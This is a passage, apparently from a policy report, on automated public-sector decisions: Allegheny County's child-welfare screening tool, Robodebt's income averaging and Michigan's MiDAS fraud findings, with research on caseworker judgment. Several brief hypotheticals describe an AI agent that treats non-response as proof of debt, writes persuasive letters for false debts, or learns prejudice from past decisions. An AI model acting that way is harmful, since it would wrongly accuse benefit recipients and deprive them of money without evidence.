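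For a time, the tool calculated some scores wrongly, mainly because database queries returned zeros where a family had a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared both the original and corrected scores with what the workers did. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017.

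The workers took the tool into account but sometimes overrode it. Among cases that deserved the mandatory flag, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases with the flag, and 43% of those flagged by mistake.

They were better still at noticing danger that the tool had missed. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, compared with around 30% of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The social workers' visits supported these choices. In the same 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated families with an understated score later received services,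 compared with 15% of the others.

Tacit knowledge may explain only part of this, because the workers had also heard the call and could open the family's records, where the correct history was still visible. An AI agent with the same access might also notice that a score did not fit the file, but an agent that received only the score could not. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably mattered that these workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. However, they did not compare veterans with newcomers, and they leave open whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

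Caution is also needed because the recalculated score is only a prediction, and a worker who followed a false flag may have had good reason to, based on the call. Some scores also differed because records changed after the call, for example when officials later named another adult as the perpetrator. This could make the workers look more perceptive than they were, though the researchers believe it affected scores less than the zeros did. The workers corrected many individual cases, but they apparently did not realise that the software had a fault. An office that relies on staff to catch individual errors also needs someone to look for patterns in those errors.

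The workers and the tool together seem to have done better than the workers alone. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%, while the share that led to no service fell from 63% to 56%. The first study found little change in the gap between Black and white children. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a follow-up by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, compared four years of the workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have done. The tool would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children sent for investigation, and the workers reduced this to 9. In interviews, the workers described weighing a family's whole situation and allowing for information the tool lacked. The smaller gap does not by itself show that the decisions were more accurate, and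 the findings on accuracy were less clear.

### Where experience misleads

Judges in Kentucky used their freedom to override a risk score quite differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail decisions there, in which judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This was one reason the racial gap in detention grew after courts began using the tool. The judges and the staff in the previous example were all experienced, and both groups presumably believed they saw something the software had missed.

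Officials also disagree far more than the differences between their cases can explain. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that Colombians seeking asylum in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In a 2013 study of American disability insurance, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated that for about 23% of applicants the result depended on how strict their examiner was. Long service cannot justify a gap as wide as the one in Miami, because at least one of the judges must have been wrong about a great many people.

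*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) defends some of this variety. Drawing on Zacka, it argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another, and that some will question a bad instruction. An office that ran the same AI system on every file could lose that protection. The argument is persuasive about an institution as a whole but offers little to the Colombian who came before the strict judge. Variety protects people when a second official with a different outlook can review the first one's decision, so its value depends on how easily people can get a review.

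Long service can also make officials harder to correct. *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats* examines how Swedish caseworkers responded when the employment service introduced a tool for assessing jobseekers' needs. Longer-serving caseworkers, especially men, tended to use the tool less carefully and follow policy signals less. Interviews suggested that years of meeting clients face to face had made them more confident. Whether that confidence was justified depends on how good the tool was.

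Caseworkers' confidence has sometimes been misplaced. In *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?*, Lechner and Smith examined how Swiss caseworkers assigned unemployed people to training and other programmes in 1998, and concluded that they did not do this very well. One likely reason is that a caseworker who sends someone on a course never sees what would have happened without it. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed that such intuition should be trusted only where situations follow regular patterns and experts get enough feedback to learn them. The hotel's January wage report meets both conditions, but the choice of a training course probably meets neither, even for a caseworker with many years of experience.

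Some of what passes for experience is prejudice. Sanford Schram, Joe Soss and colleagues tested this in *Deciding to Discipline* (2009) by giving welfare case managers in Florida invented files that differed in the client's name and history. A record of an earlier penalty made the managers more likely to recommend another for clients with typically Black names, but not for clients with typically white names. An AI agent that learned from real decisions like these would learn the prejudice too, and no individual file would reveal it.

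Other habits survive because they suit the office. Welfare applicants in British Columbia might need up to thirty forms, and staff decided which papers each person had to bring. Hicks notes that staff did not have to hand out a checklist until after 2008. They could also ask applicants during the first assessment whether they really wished to continue, which made it easy to put people off. The clerks' knowledge of which papers would satisfy the office was undocumented, but applicants lost nothing when a checklist replaced it.

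Experienced people may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on pilots who relied on automated cues and stopped looking for problems themselves. Other work they cite found that such reliance got worse with complex tasks and time pressure, which caseworkers with a long queue also face.

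Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people making public-sector decisions defer too readily to algorithms, in three Dutch experiments published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax office had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Human reviewers therefore don't inevitably defer to a machine, but an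 office can't assume that they will reject its advice when they should.

### Telling useful knowledge from habit

One way to tell useful knowledge from habit is to check whether decisions that depart from the written rule hold up on appeal or when later facts come in. For each departure, the office would record the decision the manual would have produced, then look for evidence of which decision was right. Marta's payslips provided that evidence, and they would have done so equally well if she had been wrong. On the hotline, the social workers' visits provided it for calls that the tool had scored too low.

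Appeals alone would be a poor measure. Many people who lose money never appeal, and hardly anybody appeals against a mistake in their own favour, so a caseworker who approved every claim would face very few appeals. Also, if a call worker wrongly dismisses a report, no social worker visits the family, and the county may not learn of the error until somebody calls again. An office would therefore need to reinvestigate a random sample of decisions, including generous ones and those that followed the manual.

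Assigning files by date of birth would make the comparison fairer, because each caseworker would receive a similar mix. If one caseworker's departures proved right much more often than her colleagues', the office would have good reason to ask her what she was looking at. The same method can cast doubt on a habit. In Austria, Ziegler found that the clients of caseworkers who often suspended benefits spent fewer days in employment and did not get better jobs, though he warns that the link may not be causal. But Swedish caseworkers who made more use of compulsory work programmes seemed to get better results. "Be strict" is therefore too vague a lesson to pass on to an agent, even if an experienced caseworker firmly believes in it.

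Some departures from the rules work in practice but would not survive a legal challenge. The Danish caseworker who relaxed the job-application rule for Lene may well have judged her case correctly, but the law did not allow the exception. If a sample of similar cases showed that penalties rarely helped people in Lene's condition, the legislature would have a reason to change the rule. Until the rule changed, an office could not lawfully write the caseworker's exception into an agent's instructions.

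## Dropping the check on a data match: Robodebt

In Marta's case, the trainee who followed the manual spread her annual pay evenly across the year, including months when she had not worked. Australia's Department of Human Services did the same to hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients between July 2015 and November 2019, under the scheme known as Robodebt. The department employed officers who knew how to check such cases, but took them off most cases to save money. The evidence only partly supports treating Robodebt as an example of an office that failed because it lost what its staff knew.

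### Twenty thousand files a year, then twenty thousand letters a week

Australian employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax office. Benefit recipients declare their earnings by the fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. According to the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, the department began comparing the two sets of figures in a 2001 pilot.

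The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, explains how the department used to handle differences between the two. Each year it selected the files with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 in all. A compliance officer, the department's term for a caseworker who investigated overpayments, first read the file for anything that explained the difference. The officer then contacted the recipient, who could often be expected to know the reason. If that did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to make the employer give details of what it had paid. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, from a Senate committee's inquiry, confirms that officers asked employers for the dates on which people had earned the money. The department might raise a debt only after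 these steps. Officers sometimes averaged a year's pay over its fortnights, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the result was accurate.

In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved a plan to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, 2010–11 to 2012–13. That came to about 289,000 a year, more than 14 times as many as officers had been reviewing. The plan was meant to provide most of the savings in a package worth A$1.7 billion over five years.

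Under the new process, the department sent the recipient the tax office's figure and told them to confirm or correct it online. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the figure, the computer divided the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. If the averaged pay was too high for the benefit the person had received in any fortnight, the department treated the excess benefit as a debt and could add a 10% penalty. It then took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

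Where the department had once had to establish that a debt existed, recipients now had to prove that it didn't, for periods up to five years in the past. The savings depended on keeping officers out of most cases, and the Royal Commission found that the designers had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Officers who spoke to recipients had instructions to direct them to the website.

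A limited release of the online system in 2016 covered about 1,000 people. In September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, starting as many reviews each week as its officers had previously carried out in a year.

### How averaging invents a debt

This example uses a simplified benefit rule, not the actual Australian one. A recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13, earning nothing. They declare everything correctly. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and averaging spreads this evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each.

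| | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight | Benefit lost on actual pay | Benefit lost on averaged pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,000 | A$500 | No claim | No claim |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 | A$175 |

The averaged pay exceeds the free amount by A$350, and the A$175 is half of that excess. Over 13 fortnights it adds up to a debt of A$2,275, and a 10% penalty raises the demand to A$2,502.50, even though the person owes nothing.

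Suppose another person did earn A$500 every fortnight, claimed benefit in the same 13 fortnights and hid the earnings. The employer would again report A$13,000, but this time the debt of A$2,275 would be correct. The tax record is identical for both people, so no calculation based on it can tell them apart, and neither could an AI agent that had only this record. To establish whether a debt is correct, somebody has to find out when the person earned the money.

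Averaging can also produce a debt that is too small. Someone who claimed benefit all year while hiding pay of A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights should have lost A$425 of benefit in each of those fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. Spreading the pay over 26 fortnights gives a debt of only A$4,550.

Averaging works when pay is constant, but few of the people the department pursued had constant pay. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), a critique on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, reported that most of the debts involved half a dozen jobs or more. It argued that averaged tax data was no evidence of a debt except in the rare case of one job at a steady rate. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, made a similar point on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. He noted that averaging was especially likely to fail for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

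### What the department made of silence

Marta never answered the benefits office because its letter went to empty staff lodgings. Many Australians had the same problem. The department wrote to former recipients at the postal address or online account it held, but some had left the benefit system years before and had moved or stopped checking the account. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department.

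The Royal Commission called the pilot results alarming. If the full scheme went the same way, 60% of the planned reviews, or about 520,000 of the original 866,857 cases, would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The department still launched the online system without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual phase that followed it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging.

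Some of them had responded to the letter by logging on and confirming the employer's name and the annual total, which were correct. Nobody warned them that the computer would then spread the money evenly across the period. Some of the 99,404 debts may have been about right, because some people's pay may have been steady enough for the estimate to come close. Nobody can say how many, because the department had stopped collecting the payslips that would have shown this.

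Recipients could not easily collect the payslips themselves. At least when the scheme began, the department's own website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits. Crikey (2017) reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, objected in April 2017 that recipients lacked the department's legal powers to obtain information.

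The software also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same job twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. An officer who opened the file would have had a good chance of noticing either mistake.

### What Colleen Taylor and Jeannie-Marie Blake said

Colleen Taylor joined the public service in 1984 and worked in compliance and quality review, according to Metacast's interview-based podcast episode *The woman who exposed Robodebt*. She told the inquiry that under the old system, officers had to check differences between the two sets of figures and averaged income only sparingly, The Canberra Times reported.

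Taylor saw that change before the online system existed. During the manual phase, which began in 2015, officers still handled the files, but their new instructions let them rely on the tax data if the recipient did not respond. The inquiry's exhibit list, Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022), includes January 2016 emails about her concerns. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes Taylor telling her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she called fraudulent.

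A year later, when newspapers were running many stories about false debts, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff that it had not changed how it assessed income or recovered debts. Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled and that the process had changed dramatically over the previous 18 months. Senior officials met Taylor and said they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that they would not act, and the scheme continued for more than two years. The Royal Commission later commended her, and in 2024 she received a national honour.

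Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, objected to averaging because she knew that many recipients did casual work and earned a different amount each fortnight. She told the inquiry in January 2023 that managers had instructed staff to get the job done with "no care on accuracy". She is now suing the government (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). Blake alleges that when she raised her concerns in mid-2016, her team leader told her she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer, or find a job outside the public service. She also alleges that managers checked more of her work after she testified. The government denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness, and reports of the case in July 2026 did not mention a ruling on these claims.

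Taylor's emails are the stronger evidence, because she wrote them at the time and the inquiry could read them. Besides the two women, a long-serving employee raised concerns, telling a journalist in January 2017 that officers could not check the computer's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes, and it did not address the incorrect debts. A media statement dismissed the employee's claims, although officials had already seen the need for a manual check. The Royal Commission took the new check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

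Other employees told the inquiry in anonymous submissions that front-line staff and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023). They wrote these years later, when they knew the outcome, so the submissions are weaker evidence of what staff understood in 2016.

### Knowledge lost and knowledge overruled

An office can make the same wrong decision because nobody who still works there has the relevant knowledge, or because managers overrule staff who have it and speak up. Interviewing experts before they retire can prevent the loss of knowledge, but it will do little when managers have already been told.

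Most of the important knowledge about Robodebt was overruled. In late 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its lawyers about the idea. They pointed out that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging income might be unlawful. A policy official, David Mason, called the method flawed for the same reason. In January 2015 his colleague Andrew Whitecross told Human Services that the plan was probably unlawful and also inaccurate. He added that it defeated the purpose of fortnightly assessment, which was to support people when they most needed it, as Macdonald recounts.

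The warning reached the social services minister, Scott Morrison. A briefing he signed on 20 February 2015 noted the advice that the plan would need new legislation. Less than two weeks later, the draft cabinet proposal said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) helped explain how the warning had disappeared. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Wilson had herself raised concerns about averaging in an email in January 2015. The Commission judged both to have engaged in serious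 corrupt conduct but referred neither for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It found that the other four people referred by the inquiry, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law, and the scheme continued. His review depended on what insiders disclosed. He had seen the 2014 advice, but with a false explanation that the departments had since changed the plan to deal with the lawyers' concerns.

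The legal position may have looked less settled to the managers than it does now. The lawyers wrote in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and in 2017 one of them advised that the department could use it as a last resort. But that lawyer cited no legislation or case and had been under pressure, according to the anti-corruption commission's summary of the Royal Commission's findings. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved in 2015 could have thought the plan had dropped averaging or no longer needed new legislation. Tribunals also rejected averaging in many individual appeals while the scheme was running. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not by itself establish an overpayment. Federal Court judge Jennifer Davies then ruled that officials "could not have been satisfied that a debt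 was owed", according to iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt's defective algorithm*.

None of this was tacit knowledge. The lawyers put their objection in a memo, Taylor put hers in an email, and the pilot produced a percentage, so the department did not need a skilled interviewer to draw any of it out.

Staff needed managers who would listen. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, in some cases by creating a culture that stopped people from properly raising problems, according to SBS. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address this problem. Besides proposals on automated decisions, it recommended that budget proposals to cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. It also called for the agency to genuinely consult front-line staff when designing a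 new programme, and for managers to review and answer what staff tell them.

Officials who are overruled can later leave and take their knowledge with them. Taylor felt she had no option but to leave, and the department lost an officer who remembered how the checks used to work and was willing to tell its most senior official that they were gone. According to Macdonald, some of the anonymous public servants in the inquiry's report, who felt silenced when they voiced concerns, also left the public service. These departures probably meant that some knowledge was lost, but the people who designed the scheme had received the main warnings before then.

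### What the removal of officers still explains

The manual phase suggests that keeping experienced officers did not protect recipients once those officers lost permission to act on what they saw. They were still working on the files when the department began raising debts from averaged pay. Taylor could see evidence that a debt did not exist, but she had instructions to ignore it.

But the officers had also collected facts that experience could not supply. Taylor could not have known what a stranger had earned in one fortnight in 2012. She would have asked the employer, who had to answer. Neither the department's database nor the tax office's contained that figure, and under the new process the department stopped obtaining it. This loss is easy to miss in an inventory of what staff know, because an officer does not have the knowledge until she asks the employer.

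The officers' limited time had also restricted the damage. When each review took hours of reading and phoning, the department could not pursue hundreds of thousands of people a year and had a reason to choose the most suspicious files. Once a review required little more than a letter, it could pursue nearly every discrepancy. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The same unlawful instructions would have harmed far fewer people at the old pace of 20,000 files a year.

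An AI agent could remove this limit on the number of cases without removing the check. It could write to every employer, read whatever payroll records came back and compare them with the recipient's declarations fortnight by fortnight, which would have been far too much work for the officers of 2015. But if it were told to treat silence as proof, it would produce false debts as quickly as the old software did, and might write a more convincing letter to go with each one. Nobody would receive an email like Taylor's unless someone had set up the agent to escalate conflicts between its instructions and the evidence.

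A proper check would probably have shown that the budget forecast was wrong. The Royal Commission thought officers had probably already found most of the money people really owed in the roughly 20,000 files they reviewed for each year. The forecast savings depended on hundreds of thousands of remaining differences also being debts, which calls to employers would have tested case by case. Instead, the government had to refund what it had collected through averaging and cancel the remaining debts. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to pay about A$112 million more. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the court replaced that settlement in June 2026 with one that provides a further A$475 million in compensation.

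## Deciding fraud without an examiner: Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, like the designers of Robodebt, spread people's earnings over weeks they had not worked, and it also accused them of lying. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), made tens of thousands of fraud findings, most of which the agency later withdrew.

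### What an examiner had to establish

Michigan law penalised claimants who "intentionally made a false statement or misrepresentation" or concealed important information to obtain benefits. A fraud finding therefore required evidence that the statement was false and that the claimant meant to mislead. Payroll records can often show whether a statement was false, but they provide little evidence of intent.

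In its December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in detail how MiDAS worked. Kristen Mendyk, one of five claimants in the case, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. If so, her report was false but not fraudulent. She later admitted fraud in an agreement reached during her bankruptcy, so it is hard to know which account was true.

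The agency's claims examiners used to weigh questions like this. The old questionnaire listed the facts that had raised suspicion, left room for a handwritten explanation and let claimants answer that they had made a mistake. An examiner could then distinguish someone who got one week's pay slightly wrong from someone who reported no work for 20 weeks while employed full time.

The old procedure could also be harsh. Agency policy already allowed examiners to find fraud when a claimant did not reply, and the penalties were high. In June 2012, according to a later complaint, the agency demanded that Karl Williams repay $9,875 and added a penalty of $39,500. But examiners were reluctant to make such findings, and the agency's consultants wanted to change that.

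### How the agency set the rules

CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff considered fraud findings too punitive and so avoided them. It suggested removing from the questionnaire some of the answers that led to a finding of no fraud. It also proposed spreading a claimant's earnings evenly over a period if the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

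The examiners may have been too lenient, but their reluctance may also have come from experience. Michele Gilman, a law professor whose clinic represents benefit claimants, said in Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* that most overpayments result from workers' or employers' mistakes on forms. Examiners who had read claimants' handwritten explanations for years had good reason to know this. The agency could have checked whether they were too lenient by reviewing a sample of cases in which they had decided against fraud.

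CSG also recommended stating plainly in the questionnaire that it concerned fraud and how much money was at stake, and having an examiner review each decision the software proposed. The agency adopted neither safeguard. In its call for bids, which CSG helped write, the agency asked for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". FAST Enterprises, the software company that won the contract, programmed the agency's rules as "logic trees", in which each answer leads to the next question or to a decision.

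In a later ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency who led its policy unit. Geskey said he had advised against the logic trees for fraud because findings should rest on substantial evidence, but the agency did not follow his advice. He had not reviewed the legality of spreading income. As with Robodebt, at least one objection came from an insider who could explain it.

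### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

A case usually began when the wages an employer reported did not match what the claimant had declared, or when the employer gave a different account of why the job had ended. Anthony Paris, a lawyer for claimants, told Undark that in the second situation the software assumed the employer was right. Carmelita Colvin's employer, a cleaning company, reported that she had quit, but Colvin thought it had laid her off. At a hearing in 2019, the employer acknowledged that it had relied on second-hand accounts from two other workers. An examiner who phoned the employer in 2014 might have learned this. By the time a judge dismissed the case in 2020, Colvin had lost a chance at a job with a county sheriff because of the fraud charge.

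MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online correspondence and 14 if they used the post. Many people had no reason to open their online account once their benefits ended. Some received emails telling them to check it. One of them, Patti Jo Cahoo, admitted that she sometimes deleted these messages because she was no longer claiming. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded that the person had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.

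Claimants who answered the questions could still be found to have committed fraud. An earlier opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, quotes a yes-or-no question that asked whether they had intentionally given false information. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also denied intending to deceive. The district court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent. The software still inferred intent from these answers or from a failure to reply, which might only mean that nobody had read the message.

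The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of twice the amount for sums under $500 and usually four times for anything larger. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the software started taking their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages.

Grant Bauserman went through most of these steps. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) outlines his case, and *Appellant's Appendix, Volume One* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2021) includes the agency's notices to him. He lost his job at the manufacturer Eaton Aeroquip in September 2013 and drew benefits until March 2014. At the end of that month, Eaton paid him a bonus for his work in the first nine months of 2013. The agency treated him as having earned $36,963 evenly over the 13 weeks from January to March, about $2,843 a week.

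It decided that he should not have received his weekly benefit of $362 in 11 of those weeks, which came to $3,982. The fourfold penalty added $15,928, for a total of $19,910. Eaton really had paid the money in that quarter, so anyone checking for errors had to know, or ask, what the payment was for as well as when it was made.

According to Bauserman's complaint, the agency posted its questions to his online account in October 2014, long after he had stopped using it and left Michigan for a new job. He found them in late November and replied on 1 December that he had earned nothing from Eaton in those months. Two days later the agency issued notices saying that he had been ineligible and had intentionally misled it. He appealed on time, but the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency. He also sent a letter from Eaton and a pay stub for the bonus.

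On 16 June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It declared its findings void on 30 September, three weeks after he sued, and later returned the money.

### What happened to the examiners

The agency planned to save money by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, according to the technology writer Robert Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. Charette does not say that the cuts took place, and the number of employees who left is unclear. Undark reports, without giving a source, that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. The law professor Rachael Kohl also writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the state laid off many staff, but gives no number.

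The court record shows that examiners were still involved in some cases. An examiner opened Cahoo's fraud case in May 2014, and employees opened both cases against another claimant, Khadija Cole. MiDAS then moved Cole's cases from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds. In Mendyk's file, the same steps ran automatically between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

In Michelle Davison's file, by contrast, employees' names appeared beside every relevant entry except one. The agency had sent the questionnaire to an address where Davison said she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but it did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it issued another fraud finding. She won her appeal in 2017.

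MiDAS therefore took the decision away from examiners in most cases and left them little to decide in the rest, since staff had to apply the same logic trees. Even a reliable count of dismissals would not show this second change, because an examiner could keep her job and still be unable to use her experience when a file contained no reply.

### Why the error rates differ

Four error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they describe different sets of cases.

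| Findings reviewed | Number | Share wrong or reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Made by software alone, partial review in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Made by software alone, full set | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human part, reviewed by early May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Made with some human part, full set | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate, made public in December 2016, applied only to decisions by the computer (Associated Press, 2017). Charette gives the figures for the two full sets. If the larger set of software decisions includes the cases from the partial review, about 75% of the remaining decisions were wrong. The error rate was therefore higher for those cases than for the rest, and it does not represent all MiDAS decisions. Kohl applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 56,000 errors. The two full sets imply about 44,000, or 70%.

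The state auditor found that 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the remaining 92% is not an error rate for all fraud findings.

The difference between 85% and 44% does not prove that human involvement prevented about half the errors, because the agency did not divide the cases at random, the way the Swedish job centres did when they assigned people by date of birth. Staff may have handled different kinds of dispute, with better or worse evidence.

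"Some human part" could also be a very small part. In 2012 Hyon Pak answered three of the agency's old questionnaires by hand. Two years later an employee typed the answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases, and about four hours after that the software closed them with findings of fraud. The employee did not judge whether Pak had lied. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

The agency's reasons for reversing cases are more informative than the gap between the two rates. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reports that the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 cases with staff involvement it had reviewed. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged wages over a whole quarter. These averaging cases were about a third of all those reviewed, even though a member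 of staff had taken part in every one. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, as an examiner might have done before the decision.

Some claimants whose fraud findings the agency reversed had probably committed fraud, because it reversed findings that relied on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. But the agency had accused those claimants, and many honest ones, without evidence of when they had earned the money.

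These reversals suggest that adding a person to the process achieves little if that person has the same evidence and must follow the same rule. Undue trust in a computer could have made matters worse, but it isn't needed to explain the errors. An employee who ignored the software and followed the logic tree by hand would also have found fraud whenever a claimant failed to reply. An official who approved an AI agent's decisions would make the same error if they could not phone the employer or conclude that nobody had established intent.

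### The shutdown, the courts and the replacement

Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, had the automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015 after employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor warned her that every fraud finding needed a full investigation and that an automated system could not make the finding. She replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations. In November the department formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

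State auditors also found that MiDAS had approved and paid benefits, then reversed its approvals and accused the recipients of fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). A second report called on the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). It was also very difficult to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. In one month of 2014, about 90% of more than 260,000 calls during business hours went unanswered, according to the auditor's figures in Undark.

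In a 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit, the agency agreed to suspend collection and to review the automated findings. It later reported repaying $21 million. The legislature banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. But Kohl writes that the agency still takes wages from some people who missed the deadline to appeal.

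In Bauserman's lawsuit, the Michigan Supreme Court held in July 2022, by four votes to three, that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy existed. The court assumed for this purpose that his allegations were true. The state settled that autumn for $20 million. In the federal case, the officials Geskey and Moffett-Massey won on appeal in June 2023. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton (2023) wrote for the court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

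The agency made the opposite mistake during the pandemic, when it removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay a surge of claims faster. Auditors later estimated that $10.2 billion had gone to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, Bridge Michigan reported in January 2023. The auditors asked for better human intervention in whatever system the agency used next.

The state had chosen the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency expected the work to take two years once the contract was final, and Deloitte signed in April 2023, so completion was expected in 2025. In December 2023, responding to a new audit, the agency said MiDAS was still awaiting replacement. According to Kohl, federal guidance from November 2023 bars states from making such decisions automatically without human review. Davison's file might well have met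 that requirement, because it had employees' names beside nearly every step.

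## Taking the case away from the caseworker: Indiana and Arkansas

Robodebt and MiDAS made errors about facts that an officer could have learned by asking, such as when somebody had earned a wage. A caseworker who deals with the same person for months also learns things she never thought to ask about, for example that a client can't read small print. Indiana and Arkansas removed this knowledge in different ways. Indiana split cases into tasks for whichever worker was free. In Arkansas, assessors still questioned people about their needs, but a formula decided how much care they got. Australia has since done much the same.

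### A queue of tasks in Indiana

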